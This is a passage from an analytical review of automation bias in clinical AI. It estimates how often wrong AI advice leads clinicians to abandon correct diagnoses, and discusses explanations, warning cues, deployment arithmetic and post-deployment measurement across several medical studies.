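Qualified radiographers also seem to have been more selective than students about which advice they followed. Right advice raised the radiographers' accuracy by about 15 points and the students' by 13, while wrong advice lowered it by 4 points and 10 points respectively. But the wrong-advice results come from only 39 final answers by radiographers and 53 by students, and Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

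Experience probably lowers θ, but nobody has measured by how much. Some of the apparent effect may come from trainees' lucky guesses, which they would often change on a second look even without the AI.

### Persuasive explanations

A language model can give fluent, confident reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that this strengthens automation bias, but notes that the studies it identified had not tested the idea directly. The Columbia experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, provides some of the best evidence so far.

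In its first part, 623 members of the public judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong on two of the 12 images each person saw. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer presented in one of four ways, and either before or after they gave their own. The table gives the change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
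|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heatmap of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| An explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. People were right about 70% of the time without the AI. If they were equally accurate on the images the AI got wrong, they abandoned at least 21% of their correct answers on those images when they saw only the AI's confidence, and at least 30% when they read an explanation. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), so its size is uncertain.

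The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general, much as examples did in the study by Casolin and colleagues. Low-quality explanations didn't deter people from following it. When the AI was right, participants did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heatmap or poorly chosen similar images.

The second part involved 153 primary care doctors with an average of six years' experience. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 images, which covered 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice made no clear difference to the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes expertise as a "firewall".

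The experiment can't show that these doctors rarely abandoned correct diagnoses, because their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. Even if θ were 30%, similar to the estimates in the table of studies, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by only about 3.5 percentage points. About half of the doctors recorded an answer before seeing the AI, and together they would have had roughly 22 at-risk readings. At that rate they would have abandoned about seven correct diagnoses, which would be easy to miss.

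Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the harder task by giving it to 320 medical students too. They called participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI did, and found more of them among the students. But someone who doesn't know the answers can also fail every case on which the AI is wrong, without deferring to it. A doctor who was right 11.5% of the time and ignored the AI would fail all of those cases about three-quarters of the time. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of knowledge, which would also help explain why the doctors classed as deferential had done worse before they saw any advice.

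The order of advice may matter to doctors too. Seeing the AI's answer, with a written explanation, before giving their own raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points compared with answering first. But final accuracy was about the same in both orders, and the measure of deference has the weakness just described.

Visual explanations have had mixed effects. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, they made little difference to accuracy. In the radiography study, heatmaps lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality by four to eight points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Accuracy rose again when the AI's verdict was added. Goddard's review cites one experiment in which telling people how a system reasons made their reliance on it more appropriate. None of this work reports how often an explanation led a clinician to abandon a correct judgement.

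### Difficulty of checking the advice

Liu and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that automation bias increases when a system's output is harder to verify. Clinicians who can quickly check a recommendation should therefore be harder to mislead, but an experiment by some of the same researchers gave a less clear result.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe from a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. Each list contained one medicine that would harm the patient. Depending on the scenario, the software gave a correct alert, was switched off, or missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Students could look up any medicine in a standard reference, and the researchers told them to check the alerts against it.

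| | Software off | Software wrong | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the safe medicine | 93% | 36% | 61% to 69% |
| Student caught the dangerous medicine | 51% | 22% | 56% to 100% |

The last column uses the bounds for average accuracy because no student handled the same patient both with and without the alert. The range in the first row is narrow because students working alone nearly always prescribed the safe medicine. Its values are about twice Goddard's estimate for GPs, possibly because the participants were students and because dropping a medicine after a warning may feel like the cautious choice. The alert also interrupted students as they prescribed, whereas Goddard's GPs read the advice after finishing an answer.

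The complex scenarios had eight medicines instead of three and nearly three times as much information about the patient, but this made no clear difference to errors. False alerts overturned 68% to 72% of correct decisions in the simple scenarios and 59% to 73% in the complex ones. Interrupting students with a dose calculation had no clear effect on errors either.

These results don't necessarily contradict the review. A longer list makes the whole task harder, but a student who doubts one alert can still look up that one medicine. To test whether difficulty of checking raises θ, researchers would need to keep the case the same, vary the work needed to verify the advice (for example, by removing the link to the reference), and record whether clinicians checked it. Lyell and colleagues note that in earlier experiments some people followed wrong advice even after seeing all the information that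 contradicted it.

### Confidence in the first answer

Doctors accept advice more readily when they are unsure of their own answer. Goddard's review cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl that found this for skin lesions. It also cites three experiments in which people who were more confident in their own decisions relied less on automated help. The GPs in Goddard's own study were also less confident in the decisions they later changed.

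All this evidence concerns switching in general, including switches that help the patient. Unsure clinicians are more often wrong, so they may be right to switch. None of the studies in the table reports θ separately for confident and unconfident answers, although Goddard collected the confidence ratings needed to do so.

Clinicians' confidence after seeing AI advice is a poor warning sign of a harmful switch. In the 2021 study of skin lesions, GPs' confidence rose by an average of 5.7 points after they saw wrong advice, while their accuracy fell. A hospital that asked for a second opinion only when a clinician had low confidence in the final answer could therefore miss many harmful switches.

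### Who the advice seems to come from

People may judge the same advice differently if they think a machine wrote it. Goddard's review cites experiments in which participants initially trusted an automated aid more than a human one, and relied more on a system they believed to be an expert. Radiologists may instead favour human advice. In one experiment, radiologists rated advice written by human experts as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, while doctors with less expertise in the task did not.

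The label had less effect on their decisions. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whether it appeared to come from an AI or a person. A low opinion of AI advice therefore does not seem to guarantee resistance to it, so ratings of trust or quality cannot replace counting switches. The experiment compared accuracy rather than switches, so θ could still differ between the two labels.

### Warning cues

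Clinicians might keep more of their correct judgements if they knew which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea, run by the same researchers as the earlier Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

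Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set their general expectations. The other rated each recommendation with a traffic light and a number, based on the average of assessments from three other language models. Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

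This is fairly good evidence that the cues improved the doctors' reasoning, but it doesn't show that they prevented harmful switches, because the score covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice. A red light may have stopped some doctors from following an error, but a green light may also have encouraged others to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. If it came from the other three, the cues may have done nothing to protect correct judgements.

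The trial does not record doctors' first answers, so a higher score on the flawed cases could come from doctors who did not know the diagnosis at first and worked it out because a red light made them look harder. The researchers plan to release each participant's data. Comparing the doctors' leading diagnoses in the flawed cases would show whether the cues reduced wrong answers, but estimating θ would require another trial in which doctors commit to a diagnosis before opening ChatGPT's recommendation.

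## Using the estimate in a real clinic

A hospital that knows θ can estimate how many correct judgements a particular AI would overturn:

harmful switches = cases × P(AI wrong) × P(unaided correct | AI wrong) × θ

The first three terms give the number of at-risk readings. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong on 10% of them, and clinicians working alone would get 60% of those right. If θ is 34%, the estimate for Goddard's GPs, the clinic should expect about 20 harmful switches. The AI is right on the other 900 cases. If clinicians working alone would get 15% of those wrong, and the advice leads them to correct half of these mistakes, the clinic should also expect about 68 beneficial switches.

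Now suppose a new version of the AI is wrong on only 2% of cases, and clinicians trust it so much that θ doubles.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old version, θ = 34% | New version, θ = 68% |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 100 | 20 |
| At-risk readings | 60 | 12 |
| **Harmful switches** | **20** | **8** |
| AI right | 900 | 980 |
| Clinician wrong at first, AI right | 135 | 147 |
| **Beneficial switches** | **68** | **74** |

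The new version has twice the θ but causes fewer than half as many harmful switches. Even if clinicians followed its wrong recommendations every time, it could cause only 12. A hospital that chose by θ alone would pick the worse version.

These figures are rough because θ is uncertain. If the true value for the old version is between 22% and 48%, the clinic should expect 13 to 29 harmful switches. The hospital should also use a θ corrected for ordinary inconsistency if it can.

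A workflow can prevent clinicians from switching to a wrong AI answer and still lose more correct judgements than AI advice does. Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. By their averages, AI advice corrects about 71 wrong judgements per 1,000 cases and overturns about 26 right ones, while the second procedure corrects about 149 and overturns about 69. The second procedure therefore produces more correct judgements overall, but it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

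### Weighing the two kinds of switch

Subtracting 20 harmful switches from 68 beneficial ones gives every switch equal weight. In this example, the AI does more harm than good if the average harmful switch hurts patients over 3.3 times as much as the average beneficial switch helps them.

Counts of harmful and beneficial switches don't measure the size of their effects. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues made more harmful switches than beneficial ones, yet their average error without time pressure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had the AI. In the chatbot trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose about four times as often as they fell, but the points gained outnumbered the points lost by nearly eight to one (102 to 13). Points on a test are not the same as harm to patients, however.

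Breast screening in Germany shows why the weights matter. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that radiologists were already using with patients. The radiologist reads the mammograms first. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI rates the mammograms as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert, which the radiologist can accept or reject. Radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077. After these accepted alerts, the screening centres recalled 541 women for more tests, and 204 of them had cancer.

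The other 873 accepted alerts led to no cancer diagnosis, so apparent harmful switches outnumbered beneficial ones by more than four to one. But 536 of the 1,077 women were never recalled, and for them the effect was mostly some extra discussion among radiologists. The more serious trade-off was between the 337 recalls that found no cancer and the 204 that did. Many people would accept that, although 61 of the cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have harmed some of the women.

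Doctors can also estimate the consequences on a common scale. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing the model's feedback. Physicians who had examined the same patients then estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan compared with the physician's own plan, without being told which plan was which. They measured this loss in disability-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one lost year in perfect health.

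The share of plans with very severe expected losses fell from about 3% to 2% after the feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. The average loss fell by 147 hours of healthy life per patient, but the standard error was 353 hours, so the true effect could easily have been harmful. A few severe mistakes dominate an average like this, which makes weighted harm much harder to estimate than a count of switches.

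### What may change outside the laboratory

The studies that give the clearest estimates of θ all used test cases, and clinicians may behave differently with patients.

In real clinics, AI errors may be rare enough that clinicians stop looking for them. AHRQ warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and that their vigilance may fade over time. None of the studies used to estimate θ followed clinicians through months of routine use, so there is no direct evidence of how much reduced vigilance raises θ.

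In the German data, the AI also tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal", and only radiologists using the AI software could see the tag. Screening found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the group with AI (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the group without it (2.3 per 10,000). If the groups were otherwise alike, this suggests that seeing the tag led radiologists to miss at least 45% of the cancers they would have caught in these examinations without it.

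That figure is uncertain because there were so few cancers, and the loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 70%. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI software, so the groups may have differed. And they recalled women with tagged examinations slightly more often when the tag was visible, which one would not expect if the tag had made them complacent.

Attention may also change during a working session even without AI. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million screening readings in Norway and found that both correct and false alarms became less common later in a batch. If a hospital sees more missed cancers late in the day, the AI may therefore not be responsible.

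Accountability could lower or raise θ. Clinicians may check advice more carefully when a patient could be harmed, or they may follow it because a mistake seems easier to defend when the AI recommended it. No study described here compares θ with and without real responsibility. The German radiologists were responsible for real patients and still accepted 48% of the alerts, so accountability alone does not stop clinicians from switching.

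There is slightly more evidence on time pressure. A countdown made the pathologists in Rosbach's study rely more on the AI without increasing the number of harmful switches. In a clinic, the timing of the advice may matter as much as the time available. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The developers considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Advice given that late would presumably lead to fewer switches, both harmful and helpful.

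Clinicians can often order another test instead of choosing between their own answer and the AI's. This can catch a harmful switch before it does much damage, as further assessment did for many women in the German programme. However, the AI can also influence which tests clinicians order. In the Nigerian study, the model's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. In another case, the model's advice was to start malaria treatment only after a positive test, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

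Further testing also protects patients better against false alarms than against false reassurance. A false alarm tends to lead to more tests, which may reveal the mistake, whereas false reassurance tends to end the investigation.

Clinicians' responses change as they get used to a system. At Penda, a visit counted as "left in red" if the software's last check still produced a red alert, the most serious kind. At first, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then improved the software, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

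Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with a red first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests that their unaided judgement improved, so familiarity can change the number of at-risk readings as well as θ. "Left in red" is a risky target, because it counts a visit as a failure even when the clinician rightly ignored a wrong alert. Penda judged its red alerts generally good. In a clinic with worse alerts, rewarding a low "left in red" rate could encourage harmful switches.

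### Why routine records are rarely enough

Medical records usually contain the final decision and sometimes the AI's output, but not what the clinician would have decided alone. The correct answer is often missing too, because clinics learn it only for patients they follow up. In the German programme, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to help answer this.

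In a later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues asked an expert panel to assess 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The panel rated 42 of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. These figures are not enough to calculate θ, because we would also need to know whether the clinician's original plan was right in each of the 42 cases.

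Reviewers might find the answer in Penda's logs, because the software checks what clinicians have already typed. They could compare the notes before and after each piece of wrong advice. Penda's staff did something similar with an earlier version of the tool, auditing 100 cases using the notes from before and after the AI's response. They found no harmful advice, so the audit contained no at-risk readings. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a larger review of Penda's system by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, would be a better starting point because it found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records.

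If a hospital runs the AI silently, so that clinicians make their usual decisions without seeing its output, it can measure everything in the harm formula except θ. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent trial of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The researchers had to adjust the AI's threshold because the local cases differed from the earlier data, so a published error rate may be wrong for a new hospital.

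### Measuring θ after deployment

A clinic can't ethically plant errors in the advice it uses to treat patients, so it can only study what happens when the AI makes errors on its own. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can measure | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a first reading on a random sample of cases | Observed θ | Clinicians' time, and experts to settle disagreements | Delay must not put urgent patients at risk |
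| Withhold advice at random | Bounds on the counterfactual rate | Many cases, and experts to identify the AI's errors | Some patients lose advice that might have helped them |
| Blindly reread cases where the clinician and AI agreed | Over-reliance, which includes shared mistakes | Expert time spent mostly on correct cases | The clinic must act on any errors it finds |

Recording first readings is the most direct method. Experts need to review only the cases where the first reading and the AI disagree, since a harmful switch can't happen in the others. With two possible answers, that would be 195 of the 1,000 cases in the old version's column above. The main difficulty is the number of first readings needed. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of cases and clinicians would get 60% of those right. Getting the 323 independent at-risk readings needed for a five-point margin would then require about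 27,000 recorded first readings, before allowing for clustering.

The German system already records first readings, which allows a rough estimate of θ for false alarms. If none of the rejected alerts were cancers, the radiologists had 2,029 at-risk readings and switched in 873 of them, so θ was about 43%. If 200 of the rejected alerts were cancers, θ was about 48%. Any cancers missed among the accepted alerts would lower these figures slightly.

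But accepting an alert did not always lead to a recall. Recalls that found no cancer made up only 17% of the 2,029 readings. The first readings were also partly aided, because radiologists could already see that the AI had not tagged the examination as normal.

Abaluck and colleagues recorded first plans for 660 patients. To deal with the ethical problem, they had a physician see and treat every patient independently, so the health workers' plans, with or without the AI, had no effect on care. This is very safe, but it requires a second consultation for everyone and removes the health workers' real responsibility for care, which a clinic would want to study.

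Their results suggest that health workers were poor at filtering the advice. The workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%. They were more selective about general advice to patients, following 34% and 11% respectively. None of these figures is θ, because a suggestion could make an already wrong plan worse, and the physician's plan was not always right.

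Withholding advice is easiest to justify when a hospital is introducing an AI gradually, because some clinicians would have to wait for it anyway. Penda gave its tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each site. The software also generated alerts for the other clinicians, but stored them instead of showing them. Reviewers could identify the wrong alerts in both groups and compare the clinicians' accuracy on those cases. This would give bounds on how many correct judgements the advice overturned.

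Once a hospital has good evidence that the AI helps, withholding its advice becomes harder to defend. In the example with the old version, hiding the advice in 100 cases would prevent about two harmful switches but also about seven beneficial ones.

The hospital also has to choose whether to randomise clinicians or cases. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians in the later trial because they thought people could not realistically alternate between working with and without the tool. But clinicians who have never used an AI may judge cases differently from those who have learned from it. Randomising cases avoids that difference but assumes that clinicians who know an AI is withholding its answer decide as they would with no AI at all. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction (2025)* tests this assumption in a study of 259 clinicians. If it is false, the cases without advice are a poor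 guide to unaided judgement.

Comparing patients' health is a much less sensitive way to detect harm. The later Penda trial enrolled 9,691 patients and found no clear difference in treatment failure. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Blinded rereading checks the cases in which the clinician and AI ended up agreeing, where records don't show which were harmful switches. In the old version's example, there would be about 893 such cases if each has two possible answers and clinicians never abandon a right answer that the AI supports. About 60 would be wrong, of which 20 would be harmful switches and 40 would be shared mistakes. Rereading can't tell the two apart, so it can set only an upper limit on the number of harmful switches, but it does so without changing how anyone works.

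Rereading works better for scans than for consultations, because a second radiologist can see the same image, but a reviewer of medical notes sees only what someone wrote down. In the Nigerian study, academic physicians reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the treating physicians had reported large or changing harms. The share of plans in which the academics found errors fell by 16 percentage points after the AI's feedback. For the physicians who had examined the same patients, it fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.
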